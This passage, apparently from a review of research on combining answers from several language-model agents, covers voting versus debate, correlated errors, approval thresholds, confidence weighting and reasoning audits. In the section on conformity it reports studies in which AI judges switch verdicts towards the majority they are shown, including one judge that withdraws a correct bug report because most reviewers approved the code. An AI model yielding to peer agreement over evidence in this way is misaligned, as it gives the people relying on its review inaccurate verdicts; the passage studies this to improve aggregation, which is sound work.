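These are 2024 models with seven or eight billion parameters, far weaker than current ones. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debate scored almost the same on two benchmarks (94.3% against 94.0% on word problems, and 86.7% for both on a common-sense test). Giving the agents different professional roles produced one result in favour of debate, which scored 84.2% on medical questions against 82.4% for voting. It seems fair to conclude only that debate adds little when similar agents merely show each other their answers.

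Choi and colleagues also changed the update step. When they prevented agents from changing a correct answer, five rounds of decentralised debate scored 82.9%. This requires already knowing the answer, so it isn't usable in practice, but it shows how much accuracy debate loses when agents abandon correct answers. They then tried two practical substitutes. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, and in the other, agents adopted the majority answer with 30% probability. With two rounds, each reached about 76.3%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below a plain vote.

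### When debate can beat a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reached the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, an agent reads a response as evidence about the right way to understand the question. A sound argument is more likely to come from someone who has understood it correctly, so it counts for more than a weak argument. Their theorem says that debate is more accurate than the initial majority vote if, among other conditions:

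- the correct understanding makes a correct answer more likely than any mistaken one does;
- every agent starts with at least some belief in the correct understanding;
- the agents' responses are independent of each other once the understanding is fixed;
- at least one initial response fits the correct understanding better than any other.

The last two conditions are the hardest to meet. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that independence may fail if agents copy each other or share strong biases, and after the first round the agents have all read the same responses. A single good response also doesn't always outweigh the others, because their updating formula multiplies the evidence from all responses. Suppose an agent considers the correct understanding and one mistaken one equally likely. It then reads one response that is four times as likely under the correct understanding, and two that are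 each three times as likely under the mistaken one. The odds become 9 to 4 in favor of the mistaken understanding.

The two theories differ mainly on whether agents can tell good answers from bad ones. Debate neither helps nor hurts if right and wrong answers have equal influence, but it can help if right answers have more.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses stated confidence to give correct answers more influence. Each agent scores its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and the others are supposed to consider that score. In the theoretical version, agents add confidence-weighted counts to their beliefs. If confidence tends to be higher for correct answers, the expected belief in the correct answer rises, so the process is no longer a martingale.

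In the three-agent example above, suppose each correct answer adds 1.5 to its option's weight and each wrong answer adds 0.5. The expected belief in the correct answer then rises from 0.667 to 0.757 in one round. If the two numbers are swapped because the agents are more confident when they are wrong, the expected belief falls instead, to 0.568. Language models often overstate their confidence, so Zhu and colleagues trained their models to report it accurately and to use other agents' confidence scores.

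The second change was to start with more varied answers. The system samples ten answers and keeps five, with as many different answers among them as possible. The process is still a martingale, because the agents update exactly as before, but at least one agent is more likely to start with the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions on which at least one of the five initial answers was correct rose from 79.2% to 91.0%.

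With both changes, debate beat a vote without debate on all eight reported test sets, by 0.5 to 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.2 to 6.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that gain may come from training on the tasks, or from sampling ten answers instead of five. Zhu and colleagues partly checked for the effect of training by also training agents to combine answers without rewarding accurate confidence. The confidence-trained version did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, though often by a small margin. Diversity alone was less reliable. On the full MMLU benchmark it scored 74.3% with Qwen, against 76.4% for voting, perhaps because selecting answers for variety removes information about how popular each one was.

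Agents can also be trained to judge answers privately. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's own critique to its belief update and trains the critique to favour correct answers. Under the same symmetry condition that Choi and colleagues use, its theorem shows that belief in the correct answer still drifts upward, because the critique adds information that the answer counts lack.

Another approach is to debate only some questions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a leader agent answers first. If the probabilities of its answer tokens suggest that it is confident, the system stops. Otherwise the leader consults the other agents one at a time, beginning with a critic, and revises its answer until it is confident or has consulted them all.

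With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the leader-based system scored 87.2% using about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote of seven runs scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a debate between three agents scored 74.8% with 11,800. The leader-based system was therefore only slightly more accurate than voting, but it used about a fifth of the tokens. Ordinary debate beat voting with GPT-4.1 mini on the hardest mathematics problems, scoring 86.4% compared with 84.7%, while the leader-based system scored 86.6%.

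Yoa and colleagues prove that their design need not meet the symmetry condition behind the martingale. That alone does not make debate helpful, since an asymmetric exchange can also mislead the leader. Their theorem that accuracy improves also assumes that the agents consulted often have a correct answer, that hearing it helps the leader, and that the leader does no worse when none of them has one.

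### Conformity

An agent conforms when it adopts an answer because other agents gave it, regardless of their reasons. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how much conformity matters by having seven models from seven providers judge whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then in three rounds of debate. Shu determined the correct verdicts by running the code against a full set of tests.

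One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, but the accuracy of the majority vote barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Excluding the few cases where a judge saw a tie, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judge had been shown. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection because most reviewers had approved the code.

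Shu then varied what the judges saw in the second round, using 280 pieces of code that were usable in every condition. At first, 43.2% of verdicts were unanimous.

| What each judge saw before answering again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others, only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | about 90% |
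| The others' real verdicts and reasons | about 94% |

Most of the agreement therefore appeared even when the judges received no information from each other. The displayed verdicts mainly affected which way judges changed their own. When the displayed verdicts were random, 89.5% of changes still went towards the majority shown. Adding the reasons raised unanimity by only 4.3 points, so persuasion can explain little of the agreement, although judges saw at most 400 characters of each argument.

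The models differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts after seeing real ones: GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7%, GPT-4o mini 24.1% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 26.1%. The main figures come from 291 of the original 600 pieces of code, because Shu had to drop every case in which a judge's reply was unreadable. The dropped cases were mostly contested, so the results describe relatively easy ones. In a smaller test on mathematics problems, unanimity also rose after one round, from 73.8% to 97.2%.

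### Scoring the whole debate

To counter conformity, *FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) drops consensus as a goal. The prompt includes a warning that some participants may be spreading wrong answers on purpose. Each agent must identify specific errors in the others' reasoning, check its own for the same errors, and keep its answer unless it finds a clear mistake. It may not switch because the majority disagrees.

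The system then scores every answer given during the debate, not just the final ones. Round 0 is the initial answer, and every number of points in round *k* is multiplied by 1/(*k* + 1):

- An initial answer earns 20 points.
- An agent that keeps its answer gives it another 20.
- An agent that changes its answer takes 25 points from the old one and gives 30 to the new one.

The answer with the most points wins. The reasoning is that agents told to resist pressure will usually switch only when they have found an error, so a switch is evidence for the new answer. Later switches count less because the agents have had more exposure to each other by then and may be conforming.

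Suppose three agents start with A, A and B, and agent 1 later switches to B. The final vote is two to one for B, whenever the switch happens. The score depends on the timing:

| | A, early switch | B, early switch | A, late switch | B, late switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Change in round 1 | −2.5 | +25 | +20 | +10 |
| Change in round 2 | +6.7 | +13.3 | −1.7 | +16.7 |
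| Total | 44.2 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 46.7 |

In the early case, agent 1 switches from answer A to answer B in round 1. A loses 12.5 points but gains 10 from agent 2, which keeps A as its answer. B gains 15 from the switch and 10 from agent 3, and wins. In the late case, agent 1 switches in round 2, when the points are worth a third of their full value, and A wins despite losing the final vote.

Cui and colleagues tested the prompt and the scoring rule separately. After one round of debate, average accuracy across eight benchmarks was:

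| | Majority vote after debate | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate prompt | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Prompt against conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Most of the gain came from the scoring rule. The prompt added 1.7 points when the system voted and 3.0 when it used scores. After two rounds, on six of the benchmarks, the prompt barely changed the vote's result (62.5% against 62.7%), while the full method reached 70.4%.

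These results warrant caution. Most benchmarks had only 80 questions, so one question is worth 1.25 points. The teams combined Qwen1.5-7B, an old and weak model, with a much stronger one. On most benchmarks they had four members, so a vote could end in a two-all tie that the scores would break. Both baselines took their vote after the debate. The reported comparison does not include a vote on the initial answers, which was the hardest method to beat in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

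The scoring rule also scores a switch the same way whether the agent found an error or gave in. If agent 3 in the example had conformed by switching to A in round 1, A would have led 75 points to 7.5. Shu's results suggest this is a serious risk unless the prompt actually prevents conformity.

### Choosing between drafts

A system can also have a capable model pick the best answer instead of having the agents vote or debate. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared this baseline with three more elaborate procedures on 270 questions. Five small models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, each wrote a draft. In the baseline, GPT-4o read all five and chose one. In the debate procedure, an agent defended each draft through opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments, and GPT-4o then chose a winner. In the other two, GPT-4o mini either ranked the drafts or scored them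 against a list of criteria.

The baseline won 82.5% of the time, the debate 13.8%, ranking 3.2% and scoring 0.6%. The debate used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the baseline. When the drafts disagreed most, the baseline still won 71.3% of the time and the debate 15.1%.

The size of this gap is probably misleading. GPT-4o both chose the baseline's answer and judged which method had produced the best one, so the baseline's answer had already been selected by the judge's own criteria. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o in only 68.4% of cases. The paper describes the comparisons as head to head, but the four win rates add up to about 100%, so they look more like each method's share of first places. Accuracy against the questions' reference answers would have been a better test. The study gives some reason to doubt that a staged debate helps a judge that could simply read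 the drafts, but it offers little evidence about whether agents should confer before voting, because it did not include a vote.

### Which votes to record

A system should record the agents' first answers, including any probabilities or rankings, even if it will use the answers they give after debate. A debate produces the first answers anyway, so keeping them takes almost no extra work, and nobody can reconstruct them later. The system should record them before asking agents to check their work, because Shu found that rechecking alone removed most of the disagreement.

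Votes taken before debate are especially useful for deciding when to abstain. Before debate, the majority in Shu's experiment was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and 16 of those verdicts were split. After three rounds of debate, it was wrong on 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. A rule that abstained on split votes would have caught two-thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

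Debate before the vote can also make an outside check less useful. Shu replaced the vote of one of seven judges with the result of running the code on a fifth of its tests, which could change the outcome only when the vote was four to three. The replacement corrected the majority on two pieces of code before debate, but changed no outcomes after even one round.

Votes after debate are also worth recording because they show whether the debate helped. On questions with known answers, a developer can count how often the majority moved from wrong to right and from right to wrong. *When Debate Helps* (2026) also checks whether any agent proposed the correct answer in the first place. If the correct answer is often not proposed, the system needs better or more varied agents. If it is often proposed but loses the vote, a different way of combining the answers may help.

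If debate reliably improves accuracy on these questions, the system can take its answer from the votes after the debate and use the votes before it to judge how far to trust that answer. If not, the system can skip the debate. It should not simply add the two sets of votes together, because five agents that answer twice have not given ten independent opinions.

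## Shared errors and the size of majority to require

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of agents choose between two options. Each is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's error doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single agent, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, its accuracy approaches zero.

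Five agents that are each right 80% of the time reach a wrong majority when at least three of them err:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The majority is therefore wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent. With 25 agents, it is wrong about 0.04% of the time. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a general bound of e^(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²) on the probability that the majority errs, for an odd number *n* of agents. The bound is loose for small groups (41% for the five agents above), but it shows that the error shrinks exponentially as agents are added.

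All of this assumes that the agents err independently. If five agents always err on the same questions, their majority is wrong 20% of the time, and a unanimous vote is no better evidence than a single answer. Language models fall somewhere between independent errors and fully shared ones. The higher their error correlation, meaning the more they err on the same questions, the less a vote can achieve.

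### A model of shared errors

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model in which part of every agent's judgement is common to the whole group. On each question, agent *i* has a hidden score:

*Z*ᵢ = √ρ · *W* + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

*W* is the shared part, drawn once per question, and εᵢ is the agent's own part. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The agent is right if its score falls below the cut-off Φ⁻¹(*p*), so it is right with probability *p* overall. Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

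The number ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, and it runs from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical errors). It is higher than the correlation between the votes themselves. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, if one agent is wrong, a second is wrong about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time if their errors were independent.

In a very large group, the agents' own parts cancel out, but *W* does not, because every agent has the same *W*. On a question where *W* is high enough to push most agents past the cut-off, adding more agents just adds more wrong votes in the same proportion. The error of an infinitely large majority is therefore the probability of such a question:

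Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

For *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 0.842 and √ρ is 0.775. Their ratio is 1.087, and Φ(−1.087) is 0.139, so a majority vote is wrong 13.9% of the time, even with infinitely many agents.

The table applies the model to agents that are each right 80% of the time. The values 0.24 and 0.85 are the ends of the range that Li and Hai measured for most pairs of open-weight models from different families.

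| ρ | One agent wrong | Majority of five wrong | Infinite majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 0.24 | 20% | 10.7% | 4.3% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 16.0% | 13.9% |
| 0.85 | 20% | 18.7% | 18.1% |

At ρ = 0.6, the first five agents provide about two-thirds of the improvement that voting can ever provide, and all later agents together can add only the remaining 2.1 points. A better way of counting the votes doesn't remove the problem either. Li and Hai prove that, when errors are correlated on both good and bad proposals, every rule that uses only the votes has a minimum error above zero.

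The formula assumes identical agents and a single shared factor. Real groups don't fit these assumptions exactly, though one factor accounted for most of the shared structure in the study's data.

### How correlated are real models?

Li and Hai asked 28 models to approve or reject items whose correct verdict was known. There were four tasks:

- deciding whether evidence supports a claim (400 items);
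- checking solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error (400 items);
- reviewing short programs, 157 of which contained a change that made them fail a test (357 items);
- telling true answers from popular misconceptions (400 items).

Twenty of the models were open-weight, came from ten families, and had between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters. The other eight were commercial or larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model judged every item four times, once at temperature 0 (which makes its output nearly deterministic) and three times at temperature 0.7 (which adds randomness). That produced 174,384 votes.

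Repeated runs of one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority of three runs was barely better than one run. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Using different models therefore helps but leaves a lot of shared error. Models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than models from different families after adjusting for ability and task.

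Larger groups brought modest gains on three tasks. Going from 3 to 25 different models lowered the loss, a combined measure of both kinds of mistake, by 0.05 to 0.07 on these tasks, from starting values between 0.245 and 0.527. On mathematics, the loss rose from 0.895 to 0.921. Many of the small models were close to chance at checking solutions, and at that accuracy the jury theorem predicts little or no benefit from adding voters.

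These correlations come from models that had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. When 11 open-weight models could reason step by step, their estimated correlation on bad items fell on all four tasks. Among pairs that could be measured both with and without reasoning, the drop was clear for fact-checking (by 0.19) and misconceptions (by 0.11), but uncertain for the other two tasks. The eight commercial and larger models had too few usable pairs to detect anything but a large change. The figure of 0.6 is best read as an estimate for quick verdicts by mostly small models, and it may be too high for models that reason before they vote.

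### How many approvals to require

A *k*-of-*n* rule accepts a proposal only if at least *k* of the *n* agents approve it. An ordinary majority of five agents is a 3-of-5 rule, and unanimity is 5-of-5. A higher *k* accepts fewer bad proposals but rejects more good ones, so the best *k* depends on which mistake is worse.

Li and Hai summarise the costs in one number:

κ = (share of bad proposals × cost of accepting one) / (share of good proposals × cost of rejecting one)

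The loss to minimise is the proportion of good proposals rejected plus κ times the proportion of bad proposals accepted. If good and bad proposals are equally common and accepting a bad one does five times as much harm as rejecting a good one, κ is 5.

Suppose five agents each approve 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. The table gives the results for κ = 5. Requiring only one or two approvals is worse here than requiring a majority.

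| Approvals required | Good rejected, ρ = 0 | Bad accepted, ρ = 0 | Loss, ρ = 0 | Good rejected, ρ = 0.6 | Bad accepted, ρ = 0.6 | Loss, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.35 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 0.96 |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 0.7% | 0.30 | 26.7% | 8.7% | 0.70 |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% | 0.67 | 45.0% | 3.6% | 0.63 |

If the agents are independent, the best rule is 4-of-5. A vote of four to one is then 64 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, which is more than enough to accept it. At ρ = 0.6, the same vote is only 3.6 times as likely for a good proposal. That is less than κ, so the system should require all five approvals.

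Shared errors also make unanimity a much weaker protection. Independent agents would unanimously approve 0.03% of bad proposals, while agents with correlated errors (ρ = 0.6) would approve 3.6%, over a hundred times as many.

Correlation sometimes favours a looser rule. If κ is 0.2, because missing a good proposal is the worse mistake, correlation lowers the best threshold for these agents from two approvals to one. For any group, however its errors are correlated, treating false acceptances as more serious never lowers the best threshold.

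More approvals are usually better evidence, but if agents' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a sign that they have all made the same mistake. Li and Hai construct a theoretical nine-agent example in which a unanimous vote is weaker evidence of quality than a vote of eight to one. This would matter for a system that treats unanimity as its safest signal.

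To test whether all this helps in practice, Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates and the correlations from half the items, chose a threshold, and measured the loss on the other half. The groups had between three and nine agents, and κ ranged from 0.25 to 4. With the loss multiplied by 100, the averages were:

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary majority | 60.25 |
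| From costs and error rates, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| From costs, error rates and measured correlations | 50.77 |

The total reduction was 15.7%. About 82% of it came from accounting for costs and individual error rates, and 18% from modelling the correlations. The reduction was much larger for groups containing several models (19.9%) than for repeated samples of one model (2.0%).

The correlations were hard to estimate. About 77% of the pairwise correlation tables were mathematically impossible as measured and needed adjusting, which may have limited how much the correlations could contribute. A developer with few labelled examples should probably work out the costs and error rates first, including the cost of handing a case to a person if the system can defer.

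### Polling as a test of truth

If errors are shared, asking the same models more often should not make the group much more truthful. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consensus is Not Verification* with five open-weight models of 4 to 235 billion parameters. They collected 25 answers per question from each model, and also pooled the models into groups with 125 votes.

All the questions had two possible answers. There were 100 each on reading and facts (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense) and events after the models' training data ended, plus 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The researchers compared five rules:

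- a majority vote;
- the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- a vote weighted by confidence;
- a vote weighted by how popular each model expected its answer to be;
- the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer with more votes than the agents predicted.

The last rule is designed for cases where a minority knows better. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% wrongly say yes. They expect 95% of people to say yes, while the 20% who know the answer expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is 92%, so "yes" gets fewer votes than expected and "no", the correct answer, gets more. The rule works only if some agents know the truth and expect the others to answer wrongly.

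No rule gave a consistent improvement over a single answer. On BoolQ, a majority of 25 answers raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% and that of Qwen3-32B from 74.8% to 77.0%, but changed the other three models' scores by at most 0.1 points. On future events, every method scored about 50%. (An appendix credits the surprisingly popular rule with large gains on Humanity's Last Exam, but the paper's results by model show none.)

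Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failure to shared errors. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases, so extra samples mostly repeated the same answer. In a separate test on competition mathematics, when several models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Confidence did not help, because it predicted an answer's popularity about as well as its correctness.

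Models' answers can also be correlated because the models apparently share habits of response, as well as facts and misconceptions. The researchers gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no basis for choosing, yet the choices of some pairs of models had correlations of up to 0.35.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, for several reasons:

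- With 100 questions, the margin of error is around nine points either way, so the study could easily miss a gain of two or three points.
- Scores of 50% on future events say little about shared errors. If agents have no useful information, the jury theorem itself predicts that voting won't help.
- The makers of Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that leading models got wrong, which makes it unusually hostile to a vote.
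- On Com2Sense, a majority of 25 answers scored 23 to 24 points below a single answer for three of the four models tested. That could happen only if most votes were close, but the most common answer hardly ever changed with temperature. Something other than shared errors may be involved.

The paper also attributes the success of repeated sampling in mathematics to outside checks that filter out wrong answers. But self-consistency improved arithmetic with a vote alone. A fairer reading is that polling helps when a model's most common answer is usually correct and its mistakes are scattered, which nobody should assume on questions they cannot check.

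The version accepted at ICML, a machine-learning conference, is retitled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. Its more careful summary states that polling "usually" does not make answers more truthful and that agreement is not proof. Agreement is still some evidence, since most of the unanimous answers in the medical system described earlier were right.

### Legal questions and numerical estimates

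In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 recent models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models tested by Manrique and colleagues and scored about ten points above the models' average of 74.6%, so someone who had to pick a model blindly would have done better with the vote. Their conclusion that voting does not help holds if you already know which model is best. The vote also gave equal weight to models that scored below 60%, which a system that weights agents by accuracy would avoid.

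At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen agents guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time, so a score this high doesn't show that any model had a good reason for its choice. The paper nevertheless takes it to mean that the group collectively "knows" the answer.

Numerical estimates allow a more direct test, because averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and measured errors in powers of ten.

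For each model, they split the error into a part that all its answers to a question share and a part that varies from answer to answer. If a model's answers to some question are typically 100 times too high, averaging them gives an estimate that is also about 100 times too high. With *N* answers, the expected squared error is:

μ² + *A* + *B*/*N*

μ is the model's overall bias, *A* measures how much its typical error varies between questions, and *B* measures the scatter among answers to the same question. Only *B* shrinks as *N* grows. For the median model, *A* made up 90.6% of *A* + *B*.

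That leaves little for averaging to remove. Teams of 30 runs of the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. In terms of squared error, 30 runs were worth about 1.1 independent ones:

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10

The runs did not influence each other. Once the researchers accounted for the typical error on each question, the remaining errors were uncorrelated. Independent sampling is therefore not enough to make errors cancel if every sample comes from a model with the same misunderstanding of the problem. All 15 models shared part of that misunderstanding, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones.

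Mixing models helped more than resampling one model. A team of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. But none of 4,928 possible mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. The models answered without extended reasoning and most were small, so Fortuna and Bertalanič do not claim that the same proportions hold for frontier models.

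### Examining reasons instead of counting votes

The main reply to these results is that votes throw away the most useful part of what agents produce. Two agents may give the same wrong answer while a third gives a sound argument for the right one, and a system that reads the arguments could side with the third. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor to do this. It works as follows:

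1. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings, so that the agents' arguments form a tree. Agents share a branch for as long as they reason alike.
3. At each point where the branches separate, another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the branch with the better reasoning, checking for errors in arithmetic, logic and unstated assumptions.
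4. The system follows the chosen branches to a final answer. It can also keep several branches open and compare them at the end.

In one example, three agents calculate how many pizzas to buy. One adds slices from pizzas cut into different numbers of pieces, and another counts a guest the question did not include. Both reach a wrong answer, but each mistake is easy to spot at the step where it occurs.

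The researchers also trained the auditor on pairs of correct and incorrect branches, balanced so that it could not learn to follow the more popular one. This training requires questions with known answers.

AgentAuditor was on average 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote across four ways of organising the agents and four benchmarks. Asking a model to judge the complete answers, without the tree, gave about the same accuracy as voting. The models were all small, and AgentAuditor's advantage was smaller for the stronger ones. On grade-school mathematics, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.4 to 0.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose majority vote was already right more than 92% of the time.

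The clearest evidence comes from questions where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, all of which a majority vote gets wrong. AgentAuditor answered 65.4% of them correctly on the grade-school problems and 81.8% on harder competition problems. But it also overruled the majority on 2.7% and 8.3%, respectively, of the questions where the majority was right.

On factual questions, the benefit depended partly on training. With three agents per question, the results were:

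| | MuSiQue (several linked facts) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Judge without the tree | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| AgentAuditor without training | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| AgentAuditor with training | 34.2% | 63.4% |

On TriviaQA, the judge without the tree overruled the majority on 45.7% of the questions where the agents disagreed, and its new answer was right 29.8% of the time. The trained auditor overruled the majority on 25.6% of these questions, and its new answer was right 38.8% of the time. Overruling the majority can still help when the new answer is right less than half the time, because the majority's answer is often wrong too.

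Examining the agents' reasons makes the final answer depend less on popularity, which no choice of *k* can do. But AgentAuditor only chooses among the answers the agents gave. None of the three agents had the correct answer on 83.1% of the MuSiQue questions that the majority got wrong, and on 76.2% of those in TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that better auditing cannot fix these errors.

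The system also leaves unanimous answers alone, since they contain no disagreement to audit. On MuSiQue, all three agents agreed on 40.1% of the questions, and 62.4% of those shared answers were marked wrong. On TriviaQA, 22.9% of the unanimous answers were marked wrong. Some of these may have been correct but worded unexpectedly, because the scoring required a match with a list of accepted answers. The remaining errors matter most for a system that acts on agreement, and catching them requires something the agents did not supply, such as a retrieved document, a test that runs the code, or a person who knows the subject.

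## Weighting agents and pooling their probabilities

Counting every agent equally wastes information if we know some agents are more accurate than others. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question. Agent 1, which is right 90% of the time, answers yes. Agents 2 and 3, which are each right 70% of the time, answer no, so the majority answer is no.

Yes is the better answer if the agents err independently and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The vote of an agent with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Agent 1's vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The other two votes each multiply the odds of no by 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33, or 5.44 together. The odds of yes are therefore 9 to 5.44, a probability of 62%.

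Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote can carry a weight of

log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Agent 1's weight is 2.20, and the others have 0.85 each, or 1.69 together. An agent that is right half the time has a weight of zero. One that is right less often has a negative weight, so its vote for yes counts towards no.

Over many questions, the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a majority vote. But 90% is also agent 1's own accuracy, because the other two agents can never outvote it. If a third 70%-accurate agent joins, the three weaker agents can outvote agent 1 when they all agree, and the weighted vote's accuracy rises to 91.0%.

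Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the weight to *K* options, where it becomes log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). An agent that is right 40% of the time has a negative weight on yes-or-no questions but a weight of 0.69 on questions with four options. They prove that, for independent agents, no rule using only votes and accuracies does better. If all agents are equally accurate, the rule reduces to plurality voting.

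The proof requires each agent's errors to be spread evenly over the wrong labels, which Ai and colleagues arrange by shuffling the order of the options. Shuffling does not make agents independent, because they can still choose the same wrong option wherever it appears, as Manrique and colleagues' models usually did.

### Where the accuracies come from

With labelled questions, a developer can count how often each agent is right, but a small sample gives only a rough weight. An agent that gets 45 of 50 questions right might have a true accuracy from about 78% to 97%, and so a weight from about 1.3 to 3.4. A perfect record would give an infinite weight, so the counts need smoothing, for instance by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one.

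A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes an agent makes. A confusion matrix does, by recording how often the agent gives each answer for each correct answer. If an agent approves 95% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by 0.95/0.40 ≈ 2.4, while its rejection multiplies the odds that the proposal is bad by 0.60/0.05 = 12.

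The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979 for human raters, estimates these matrices without labels:

1. Start with a guess at the correct answers, such as the plurality winners.
2. Use the guesses to estimate each agent's confusion matrix and how common each answer is.
3. For each question, multiply each answer's overall frequency by the probability that the agents would reply as they did if it were correct. Rescale the results to add up to 1.
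4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until they stop changing.

The method has no outside evidence of which answers are correct, so it rates agents largely by how much they agree with the others. *WISE* (2025), which uses a version of the method in debates, describes it as amplifying agents that consistently align with the majority. If most agents share a misconception, an agent that answers correctly gets a poor rating. A few labels can help. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human annotations to set the starting values for two language models.

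Dawid–Skene also needs many questions, because a confusion matrix for *K* answers has *K*² cells. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) tested this with five models that rated news summaries on a five-point scale. With 1,600 summaries, the correlation with expert ratings was 0.555 for Dawid–Skene and 0.521 for a plain average. With 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn's own method, which estimates only *K* parameters per model, scored 0.556 with 1,600 summaries and 0.550 with 50.

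Even with enough data, the extra complexity may not improve the results. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority voting beat Dawid–Skene for groups of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

Bayesian versions start with a prior belief about each row of the matrix, so a few observations cannot move the estimates too far. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* adapts the idea to free-text answers. Its method treats the probabilities that models give to their answers as noisy evidence of truth, allows for answers with related meanings, and learns each model's reliability and calibration together. On three question-answering datasets, the method identified true answers and abstained from false ones better than existing methods did.

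### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agents' answers to unlabelled questions also show how often one agent gives a particular answer, given another agent's answer. Ai and colleagues call this second-order information. On yes-or-no questions, two independent agents with accuracies *x* and *y* agree with probability *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), because they agree when both are right or both are wrong.

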